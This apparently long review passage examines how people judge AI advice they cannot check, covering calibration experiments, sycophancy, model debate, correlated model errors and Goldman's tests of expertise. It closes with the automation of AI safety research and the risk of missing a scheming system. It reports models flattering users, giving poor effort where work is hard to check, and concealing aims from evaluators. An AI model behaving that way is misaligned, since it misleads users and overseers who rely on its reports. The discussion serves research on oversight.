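| Model and questions | Discrimination by internal confidence | Discrimination by users |
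|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore contained useful information about their own errors that their explanations did not convey. Users were also worse calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because users were overconfident. Users' calibration error with GPT-3.5 was about 29 percentage points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

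The choice of questions probably made users look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right. Someone who expected the models' usual performance would have overestimated them on this set. But the choice of questions poorly explains why users had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, because that ability doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong.

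In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations of three lengths with three degrees of certainty. People trusted longer explanations more, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". This fits the idea that readers treat length as a sign of quality.

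People lowered their confidence when the model said it was not sure. To test a remedy based on this, the researchers selected cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared when that confidence was low. In these cases, users' calibration and discrimination both moved closer to the model's. The researchers simulated the remedy using replies they had already collected, so participants never used a model that worded all its answers this way.

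The matched wording did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They had a better idea of which answers to doubt, but didn't know enough to replace them. Across these experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. Better-matched wording would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer or ask an expert.

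Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models' explanations sound more confident than they should. Preference training may reward the long, convincing explanations that people like. A model that has committed to an answer may also then write whatever best supports it. The experiments didn't test either reason.

### Overestimating one's own work

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked people to judge their own performance after working with a model. In the first of two studies, 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT on the same screen. On average, they got 13.0 right, compared with 9.5 in an earlier study of people without AI, but thought they had got 16.5 right.

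AI may not have caused the participants' overconfidence. The second study included its own comparison group without AI and promised participants extra pay for accurate self-assessment.

| | Number right, out of 20 | Number they thought were right | Overestimate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 0.61 |

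Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly the same amount and were equally poor at telling which of their answers were right. AI raised both people's scores and their estimates of those scores. On this test, at least, there is little sign that it made people worse at judging their own work.

The comparison looks less favourable to AI when it is based on mistakes. People with ChatGPT made 6.7 mistakes on average and thought they had made 2.9. People without it made 10.3 and thought they had made 6.4. The AI users therefore overlooked a larger share of their mistakes, which matters when someone is deciding whether their work needs another check.

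These participants were rating their own answers, but many had adopted ChatGPT's. In the first study, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. Participants' average score was slightly lower than ChatGPT's alone. In the second study, people with ChatGPT reported an average confidence of 86 out of 100 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong. People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated themselves slightly more.

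### When the model is usually wrong

ChatGPT was right about two thirds of the time on the law-school problems. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro (2026) studied what happens when an AI's advice is mostly wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the researchers chose questions that models typically get wrong, such as the colour of a team's uniform in the film *Bend It Like Beckham*.

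| | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 44% | 3% |
| Accuracy | 27% | 9% |
| Confidence | 30% | 76% |

People's confidence exceeded their accuracy by three points without advice and by 67 points with it. If the first two rows are shares of all the questions, the share of wrong answers rose from 29% to 88% with advice. People also almost stopped saying "I don't know", which is especially worrying because someone who knows they don't know the answer can watch the film to find out.

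The experiment can't show how often this happens, because the researchers picked questions the AI would get wrong. It is sensible to trust a source that is usually right, even though doing so will look foolish on the questions it gets wrong. Whether AI advice makes people more accurate overall depends on how often the model is right and how much its right answers help.

Correct AI explanations may help users less than one would hope. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. With so few students, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

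### Corrections that users miss

Sometimes a model corrects a user's mistake, but the user doesn't register the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond to requests that contain a false statement. In some requests, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms or study materials about the statement, and in others, a professor asked for academic papers. The models objected to the statement in 65% of their replies to such requests.

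Many of the objections were easy to miss. The replies averaged 47 lines, and the objection usually took up two or three. Models often phrased objections indirectly, such as by calling a false claim "an oversimplification". In addition, 29% of replies mixed objections with praise or agreement, usually with the agreement first.

The researchers then showed replies to 300 paid online workers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Participants rated how accurate the false statement was, read a reply, listed search terms they might use, and rated the statement again. Each person saw five replies of one type. The table gives the share of final ratings in which participants judged the false statement somewhat or very inaccurate.

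| Type of reply | English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Said plainly that the statement was wrong | 47% | 44% |
| Objected only indirectly | 29% | 29% |

For these two groups, only the plain correction reliably shifted beliefs in the right direction, and it still left more than half of the ratings wrong or undecided. For the Chinese speakers, the only reliable corrections began with agreement and then objected indirectly. It isn't clear why, and language may not be the reason, because the three groups also differed in education.

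The task may have made the corrections easier to miss, because participants were looking for search terms and the statements came from difficult exam questions. But people often skim chatbot replies for the part they asked for. Someone who asks for help with a letter and mentions that their sister "only cares about money" may copy the draft and skip the sentence suggesting that she could have other reasons. The study didn't test cases like this because it needed statements that were definitely false.

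One possible remedy was to start the model's reply with "Wait a minute" and let it continue. This often made models object to more false statements, but they sometimes objected to true ones too.

### What people say and what they do

Most of these experiments measured people's reported confidence, which can differ from their behaviour. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated a reply lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed them about as much as when they thought it didn't. In the UK trial, most people followed the model's personal advice even when the stakes were high.

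Surveys of how much people trust AI with different tasks could mislead. Someone might say they would trust a model with a spreadsheet but never with a family quarrel, then follow its advice about their sister a week later. The survey question is about AI in general, whereas during the quarrel they have sensible-sounding advice in front of them and no better idea of their own. People who bring their quarrels to a chatbot are also likely to trust it more than average. Low stated trust in AI for personal matters would therefore be weak evidence that its users are cautious.

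### Are users worse judges where answers are hard to check?

None of these experiments settles whether users are worse judges of hard-to-check answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that users told right answers from wrong ones about equally well in trivia and physics. Trivia is usually easier to look up, but participants had to judge it without looking anything up, so in the experiment it was just as hard to check as the physics.

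A better test would give everyone the same questions, let only half of the participants check some of the answers, and then compare the two groups' confidence in answers that neither had checked. In the student experiments by Jones and colleagues, which came closest to this design, people learned to distrust an inaccurate model only when they received feedback.

If users trust right and wrong answers almost equally, they will probably be more overconfident where models are weaker, because their calibration error depends mostly on how often the model is right. Suppose a user gives every answer an 80% chance of being right. They will be perfectly calibrated in a field where the model is right 80% of the time, and overconfident by 40 points in one where it is right 40% of the time. Whether this makes users more miscalibrated about personal advice depends on how often the advice is bad, which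 nobody has measured well.

Trust may also carry over from one field to another, as distrust did in the betting game. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on how people generalise from a few examples. People expect a friend who is fussy about grammar to be good at constructing sentences too, and they form beliefs about language models in a similar way. A user who has watched a model write good programs may expect its advice to be equally good.

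Models are weaker on local culture, and outsiders can't easily check their answers. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions about topics such as history, beliefs and customs in 11 language groups. The researchers could mark the answers because each question had a single correct one, but a visitor asking about mourning customs in Thailand might not notice if the reply was wrong.

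| Model | Right | Declined to commit | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% |

Most models gave very little warning that an answer might be wrong. GPT-5.5 answered almost every question and got more than two fifths of them wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 gave fewer right answers but half as many wrong ones, because it often didn't commit to an answer. That might make it safer for users who can't check the answers, though those who can might prefer a model that almost always gives one. The question writers reviewed or revised questions that were easy for models, so models would make fewer errors on everyday questions.

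All of these measurements rely on questions with known answers, which limits what the experiments can show. The experiments are good evidence that people who don't know a subject can't spot errors just by reading a model's explanation. They are much weaker evidence about family advice, where a user asking about a sister knows her and may see at once that she would find a particular sentence patronising.

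### Does the model's own confidence help?

Users discriminate poorly, so it might help to ask the model how sure it is. This works well for some models on some questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash for an answer and a confidence score on 99 trivia questions. The scores had a discrimination of 0.94 for Claude and 0.96 for DeepSeek, though these figures are rough because the models made only eight and nine errors. Both results are far better than those of the on-device model whose stated confidence was barely better than chance on trivia, and of the users in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, although those users saw different questions.

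The confidence scores also depended on how the researchers asked for them. When they kept an answer fixed but reworded the question about it, or asked for the chance that it was wrong instead of right, confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed the 80% mark, so a user who trusted anything above 80% would have changed their mind about those answers because of the wording.

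Asking the same question several times was a poorer guide. Meyer and colleagues had each model answer three more times and counted how often its answers agreed. DeepSeek repeated its original mistake in all three new answers for four of its nine errors, and Claude did so for two of its eight. A user who asks about the sister four times and gets the same advice each time therefore still doesn't know whether the advice is good.

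Models can also be biased towards their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions and asked how likely a given answer was to be right. They presented the answer sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as the user's. Confidence in the same answer averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when it was presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. Sycophancy alone should have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

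One proposed fix is simply to present the model's answer as the user's when asking how confident the model is that the answer is right. This reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. But the models had to rate all four options for each question, and three of the four were wrong, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have improved their calibration. The same fix might make a model that is right nine times in ten underconfident.

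The same paper compared each model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. This training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but increased calibration error by 13.1. Using the chat format added another 2.7. The training combines several methods, including preference training, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Confidence without an answer key

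Developers can correct an overconfident model if they can mark its answers. They collect thousands of answers with stated confidence and find the share that are right at each confidence level. If only 70% of the answers given at 90% confidence are right, developers can display 70% instead or train the model to give that figure. This method doesn't work for tasks such as writing a letter to an estranged sister, because nobody can determine what share of the letters are right.

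Even a slightly faulty answer key can make a model look overconfident, because correct answers given with high confidence are marked wrong. Meyer and colleagues found that their trivia key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, when the model's answer of eight was correct. Other correct answers had lost marks over details such as a missing first name. After they made corrections and removed one disputed question, measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Claude.

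Expert opinion could serve as an answer key for personal advice, but it would be much less reliable than an answer key for trivia. The professionals who graded advice for the UK trial agreed only slightly or moderately on how harmful it was. A model trained to match such a panel would learn to predict the panel's verdicts. If it reported 80% confidence in its advice, that would mean about 80% of the panel's verdicts on such advice were favourable, and the panel might be wrong.

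Developers could also calibrate a model on checkable questions and hope that it stays calibrated on hard-to-check ones. Meyer and colleagues found some reason for caution even among factual questions. When DeepSeek wrote short biographies, its average confidence was 92% in claims that the evidence supported and 83% in claims that the evidence contradicted. The evidence contradicted only five claims, but DeepSeek gave one of them at least 90% confidence. The study didn't cover subjective advice.

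Developers can properly test some of the advice. If a model told thousands of users how likely they were to get a reply within two weeks, and enough of them reported back, its developers could calibrate those forecasts against the outcomes. The model's view that writing was better than phoning is a causal forecast, so they could calibrate its confidence in that view only with randomised trials.

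## When is it reasonable to rely on a judgment nobody can check?

People relied on experts they couldn't check long before language models existed. A patient can't retrace a surgeon's reasoning, and a juror can't redo a chemist's analysis. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) disagreed with some philosophers' conclusion that such trust has to be blind. He asked how a novice could reasonably decide which of two rival experts to believe, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the rivals' expertise (including qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records.

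The user who quarrelled with their sister is consulting only one model, but the same evidence could help them decide whether to follow its advice, ask a friend or trust their own hunch. None of the five requires them to know the right answer already.

### Arguments and debates

A novice can seldom judge an expert's argument directly, because they can't tell whether many of its premises are true. But if two experts debate and one rebuts every point while the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more. Goldman was warier of quick, smooth replies, which a well-coached witness can give without knowing much. Language models reply quickly and smoothly on almost any subject, so these qualities are almost no evidence that a model is right.

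Some safety researchers have proposed having models debate each other, hoping that the side defending the truth will find it easier to expose the other's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with non-experts. Each question was about a little-known development, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, and had one true and one false answer. Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others saw a single copy argue for one answer, which could be false.

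| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The starting figures are low because the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the other group, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean.

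Readers' more confident judgments after a debate were somewhat more likely to be correct. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61% of judgments made after the debate were correct. Among the 28% made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct.

Results were less predictable with a second model as the judge. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

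According to Carro and colleagues, earlier experiments found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but gave no consistent advantage otherwise. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a design that gives the debaters reference sources to cite. Such a debate can help because each side has a reason to quote whatever hurts the other's case, and an outsider can look up the quotations. Two models debating the letter to the sister would have no such sources to quote, since both would know only what the user had typed.

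### Agreement between models

Asking several advisers seems an obvious precaution. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if the guru is usually right. A second opinion is further evidence only if

chance that the second adviser agrees when the first is right > chance that the second agrees when the first is wrong

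Suppose a model is right in 70% of two-way choices, such as whether to write or to phone, and a second model gives the same answer. (The numbers are invented.)

| Second model | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Shares many of its errors | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Is independent and equally accurate | 70% | 30% | 84% |

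Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

A model's agreement with itself can be even less informative. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed experiments in which a model answered each question 50 times. On a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4.1 agreed with itself strongly, giving the same answer at least 80% of the time, in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% of all cases. Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step, with 72% right under strong agreement and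 58% overall. These models are now old, and Ding chose benchmarks that were difficult for them. A smaller check on Claude models found that models from different companies shared some confident errors.

Agreement among models can also show that the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gave 37 models a test of more than 12,000 questions. On one question, all 37 chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six others, 36 of them did. The paper traces such agreement to flaws in the test. People could discover these flaws because they could re-examine the answers. When nobody can do that, agreement alone doesn't show whether the models are all right or all wrong.

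Letting models discuss a question can remove whatever independence they had. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told them to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, and those in the majority 5%. In panels of identical models, a lone judge that was right switched more often than a lone judge that was wrong. Panels of seven judges drawn from several different models did better, with accuracy rising from 58% to 64% after discussion. A user who wants a second opinion on the letter should therefore ask a different company's model, without showing it the first model's answer.

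### Appraisals and interests

Benchmark scores are like a doctor's qualifications because someone who knows the subject has tested the candidate. But in the UK medical study, models with high exam scores often failed to help their users. There are also few benchmarks for questions without agreed answers.

Informed opinions about models' conceptual work also differ. Carlsmith, who had found frontier models helpful for thinking through conceptual questions, wrote in 2025 that they were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. A year later, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that models seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. Both could be right, since a model can beat most undergraduates without doing its best, but neither opinion is based on a measurement.

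Carlsmith also points out that philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which conclusions are true. So an expert's approval of a model's argument is better evidence that the argument deserves attention than that its conclusion is correct.

A novice can often find evidence about interests more easily. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot's maker has a stake in whether the user comes back, though not in whether the user writes or phones. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were keener to return to an adviser that took their side.

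Goldman worried more about a bias that affects a whole field, because then the other experts a novice might consult share it. Preference training could cause such a bias. If several companies train their models on what users like, a second company's model may flatter the user in the same way as the first company's.

### Track records and two hypotheses

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone today can tell whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will see for themselves. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice who lacks their special knowledge can still infer that they have it. Forecasting tournaments test models in the same way.

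A short calculation shows how much a track record can prove. Hypothesis A is that a model's answers track the truth, and hypothesis B is that they track approval. The user begins by thinking A and B equally likely, and again the numbers are invented. Both hypotheses predict with probability 0.9 that the letter will please the user. When it does,

odds of A to B = 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.9) = 1

so the user has learned nothing about which hypothesis is true, however pleased they are.

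Suppose the user also has five older answers from the model that they couldn't check at the time. The results are now in, and all five were right. If A is true, each success had a probability of 0.8, and if B is true, 0.5:

odds of A to B = (0.8 ÷ 0.5)⁵ ≈ 10.5

chance of A = 10.5 ÷ 11.5 ≈ 91%

Failures count heavily. With four successes and one failure, the chance of A is only 72%, and with three and two it is 40%, so a user who remembers only the successes will be badly misled. Even at 91%, the model's next answer is less certain than that, because A allows for one wrong answer in five. The chance that the next answer is right is

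0.91 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.5 ≈ 77%

This reasoning assumes that the next question resembles the five the user could eventually test. A third hypothesis, C, is that the model tracks the truth on questions whose answers eventually come out and tracks approval on all others. C is quite plausible, because developers can reward correct answers to the first kind of question but often have only people's preferences to train on for the second. It also predicts the five successes exactly as well as A. If the user initially gives each hypothesis a one-third chance, the successes reduce B to about 5% and leave A and C at about 48% each. Further successes would nearly eliminate B but could never distinguish A from C.

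The most useful track record therefore comes from questions as similar as possible to the one that nobody can test. For advice about the sister, forecasts of how relatives behave after a row would be better evidence than forecasts of inflation. Judging which questions are similar takes some knowledge of the subject. Critics of Goldman have similarly argued that a novice would need expertise to use any of the five kinds of evidence well. That objection seems stronger when someone is assessing a model's physics than when they are assessing its advice about a sister they have known for forty years.

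### Making more of the question checkable

The user can also shrink the part of the question that nobody can check. A solicitor can check any legal claims in the advice, such as who owns the mother's flat, and if the model got those wrong, the rest of its advice may be wrong too. The user can write down the model's forecast of the sister's reply before sending the letter and later compare it with what happened.

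The user can also open a new conversation and ask for advice as the sister, describing the quarrel from her side. If the model tracks approval, it will tend to side with whoever is asking. Suppose a model that tracks the truth reaches the same verdict on who should apologise in 80% of such pairs of conversations, and one that tracks approval does so in 20%. A single match would then raise the chance of A over B from 50% to 80%. This test also helps to distinguish A from C, because the user runs it on the hard-to-check question itself.

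But a model can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. One that always tells the younger sibling to apologise would pass, and so would one that tells both sides they have a point. The user also has to describe the sister's side fairly, which is difficult during a row.

Cunningham predicts that documents will increasingly come with a checklist of properties that several models have verified, such as accurate factual claims and a consistent argument. Some work divides naturally into such checks. A model can compare a tax return with each relevant rule, or confirm that every case a legal memo cites is real. For the letter, the checks might be whether it apologises for the user's tone, leaves out the money and makes no claims about the sister's motives. Agreement among three models would be weaker evidence than it looks if the models share errors.

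A letter could also pass every check and still hurt the sister. Cunningham distinguishes between properties people can judge from the text itself and those that depend on the outside world, and the sister's reaction is the second kind.

Even if the user knew every fact, they would still have to weigh values. They might be sure that giving up their share of the flat would end the quarrel and still not know whether peace was worth the money, or whether they would lose their self-respect by giving way.

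### Extending trust from what people have checked

One view is that people should trust a model on questions nobody can check if it has done well on the questions they could test. Goldman makes a similar allowance for humans, arguing that a novice can reasonably place some trust in people trained by an expert with a proven record. Extending trust this way is easiest to defend when the new task needs the same skills and training would not have rewarded something different. A mathematician might reasonably expect a model's new proof to be right if its last fifty proofs had passed checking.

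In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that models' good writing does not justify relying on their judgment where nobody can check it. Like DiGiovanni, they separate tasks that are only hard to define from tasks that people judge badly. They add that developers can train models directly on good writing because people recognise it. This is hypothesis C, and no number of good proofs from a model would rule it out for family advice.

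### Considerations and verdicts

A more cautious approach is to use a model as a source of considerations and leave the verdict to the person. A user who reads in the model's answer that the sister had been caring for their mother alone can judge whether that is true and whether it matters, so the remark is as useful from a chatbot as from a priest. This takes much less trust in the model than accepting the advice "send the letter".

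They still need to trust it somewhat, because the choice of considerations can decide the matter. Giving six reasons to write and one weak reason to phone amounts to recommending writing. A consideration can also be persuasive but wrong, like the mistaken objection about Bertie and Madeline that Claude Opus 4 rated highly.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes instructing models to act as advisers rather than decision-makers, but still to make a recommendation if the user wants one and has given enough context. Under these instructions, when the stakes are high, a model should question how the user has framed the choice and whether they should be deciding quickly or alone. It should say when it disagrees, and if it raises an ethical point the user didn't ask about, it should do so openly, with a phrase such as "One thing I'll flag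 separately".

In one test case, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after ambiguous warnings from the safety team. Forethought's ideal answer suggests options in between, such as a 90-day pause with criteria for resuming. It also warns that believing your own company has a better safety culture than its rivals is self-serving and hard to verify. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly gave detailed strategic analysis and rarely questioned how the decision was being made. The note calls its conclusions very tentative, and they are based on only a couple of days' work and its author's personal preferences about the replies.

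For the quarrel, a model following these instructions might ask whether a letter was the best approach and whether a cousin who knows both sisters could help. These questions would address one of the main failures in the medical study, where people left out information the model needed.

But the proposal still relies partly on the user's approval. The model is supposed to challenge the user's framing if they would thank it for doing so, "either now or in hindsight", and to hold back points they might find preachy. Thanks given now measure how good the answer seems, and after a family quarrel, thanks in hindsight may not be a much better guide to how good it is.

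### Moral testimony

Philosophers disagree about whether people should ever rely on moral testimony, which means accepting a moral claim simply because someone else makes it. Few people object to taking a stranger's word for when a train leaves, but it seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable adviser said so, without seeing why it would be wrong.

One explanation is that nobody can identify the moral experts. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about moral questions, and no later event, like the eclipse, shows who was right, so the best of Goldman's five kinds of evidence is missing. Another is that a person who adopts someone else's verdict doesn't understand why it is right, so they can't apply it to the next case or explain themselves to the people it affects. If the user apologizes only because a chatbot recommended it, the apology may not mean much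 to the sister.

Defenders of moral testimony reply that people rely on it all the time and are often wise to. Someone who knows that anger makes them unfair has good reason to accept a calm friend's view that they went too far in a family quarrel, even if they can't see it yet.

This is a good reply on behalf of the friend, but it works less well for a model. The user would be deferring to escape their own bias, and a sycophantic model is likely to repeat that bias. This worry becomes much smaller if the model gives the same verdict when the user asks as though they were the sister. The objection about understanding applies equally to friends and models, and the user can answer much of it by asking for the reasons and thinking them through. So the case against deferring to today's models on moral questions rests mainly on how developers train them, and less on any principle that would also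 exclude human advisers.

### The comparison with human advisers

One could reply to all these doubts that human advisers are no easier to check, as Gooen did about strategists. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' and that experts are prone to much the same biases.

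The reply is right that a user shouldn't reject a model for lacking a proof of reliability that no friend could supply. But if neither adviser has earned much trust, that is a reason to be cautious with both, not to trust the model more. Two models may well make the same mistake, which is less likely with two friends who lead different lives. A friend may also know the sister and hear later how things went. But the model is available at midnight and has no grudge against anyone in the family.

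How sure the user needs to be depends on what they could lose. Suppose that acting on good advice brings a gain G and acting on bad advice brings a loss L, each compared with doing nothing. Acting is then worthwhile on average if

chance that the advice is good > L ÷ (L + G)

If the possible loss equals the possible gain, the user only needs to be more than 50% sure, so the 77% from the earlier example would justify sending a friendly letter. If the loss would be 99 times the gain, as it might be for cutting off all contact or signing away the flat, the user would need to be more than 99% sure. In the UK trial of personal advice, people followed high-stakes advice nearly as readily as other advice, which is hard to justify by this rule.

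### Conceptual research on AI safety

The stakes are highest when AI companies rely on models to help make later models safe. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Carlsmith argues that if AI speeds up AI development, human safety researchers will be too few and too slow to keep up, but that AI as good as the best of them could let safety research keep pace.

Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part because experiments expose mistakes. The conceptual part, which researchers have to judge mainly by thinking about it, is harder to automate. It includes working out which dangers to expect and judging whether the evidence shows that a system is safe.

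Carlsmith is hopeful that automated experimental research could improve how people judge conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people spot them. They could also study how models' behaviour carries over from easy tasks to harder ones that people can still check, and use that to predict their behaviour on tasks nobody can check. Carlsmith cautiously expects that building an AI able to do top-level alignment research won't require major conceptual advances that no experiment can test.

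Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, think this sort of plan could produce a safety assessment that is convincing but disastrously wrong, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. The assessment would be an estimate of the chance that the next system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues aims of its own.

One of their main concerns is the problem of Goldman's guru in another form. Suppose ten AI-written papers each find evidence that the next system is safe, and that each finding is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. (These numbers are invented too.) Starting from even odds,

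ten independent papers: chance of scheming = 1 ÷ (1 + 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%

ten papers that stand or fall together: chance of scheming = 1 ÷ (1 + 2) ≈ 33%

The papers might share an assumption about how models behave, or come from copies of one model with the same blind spots. Even if every paper is sound given its assumptions, the total could be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

Human researchers also make correlated errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI errors could be harder to find. Training for human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers often miss. Models also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and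 so revealing to the model under examination that it is being tested. And physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without serious harm, whereas a mistaken safety assessment might not become clear until the approved system causes harm.

Debate between models helps only partly. It can break a large question into smaller ones, but some of those will still need judgment, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Bowkis and colleagues also say that existing methods cannot satisfactorily combine the answers when their uncertainties are correlated.

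A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay adds that research on making AI more capable eventually faces an outside test, such as revenue, and can recover from failure, while safety research relies only on fallible human judgment and may not get a second attempt. If so, AI could speed up the dangerous research more than the safety research. Greenblatt similarly predicts a period in which even very capable models produce poor work that looks good wherever checking is difficult. He thinks people will probably be able to notice this at the time but may find it hard to fix.

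Greenblatt nevertheless sees no good alternative to handing safety work over to AI once systems are capable enough, apart from gaining more time. Much of the disagreement is about what the alternatives are. If the alternative is a small group of people making the same judgments in a hurry, relying on models could be the better choice even though nobody can show that they are reliable. If developers can slow down, the case for relying on models is weaker, because people would have time to examine the arguments themselves.

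The two sides agree on much of what to do next. Bowkis and colleagues also want experiments on problems whose answers are known to experts, or to the researchers, but not to the person supervising the model. If a supervision method fails in these experiments, nobody should trust it with the real task. Success would leave hypothesis C possible, so it can't by itself justify the near-certainty that a decision with catastrophic risks requires. It could still justify using models' conceptual work to find dangers that people have missed, because someone can often investigate a specific warning, and a false alarm does far less harm than a false assurance.
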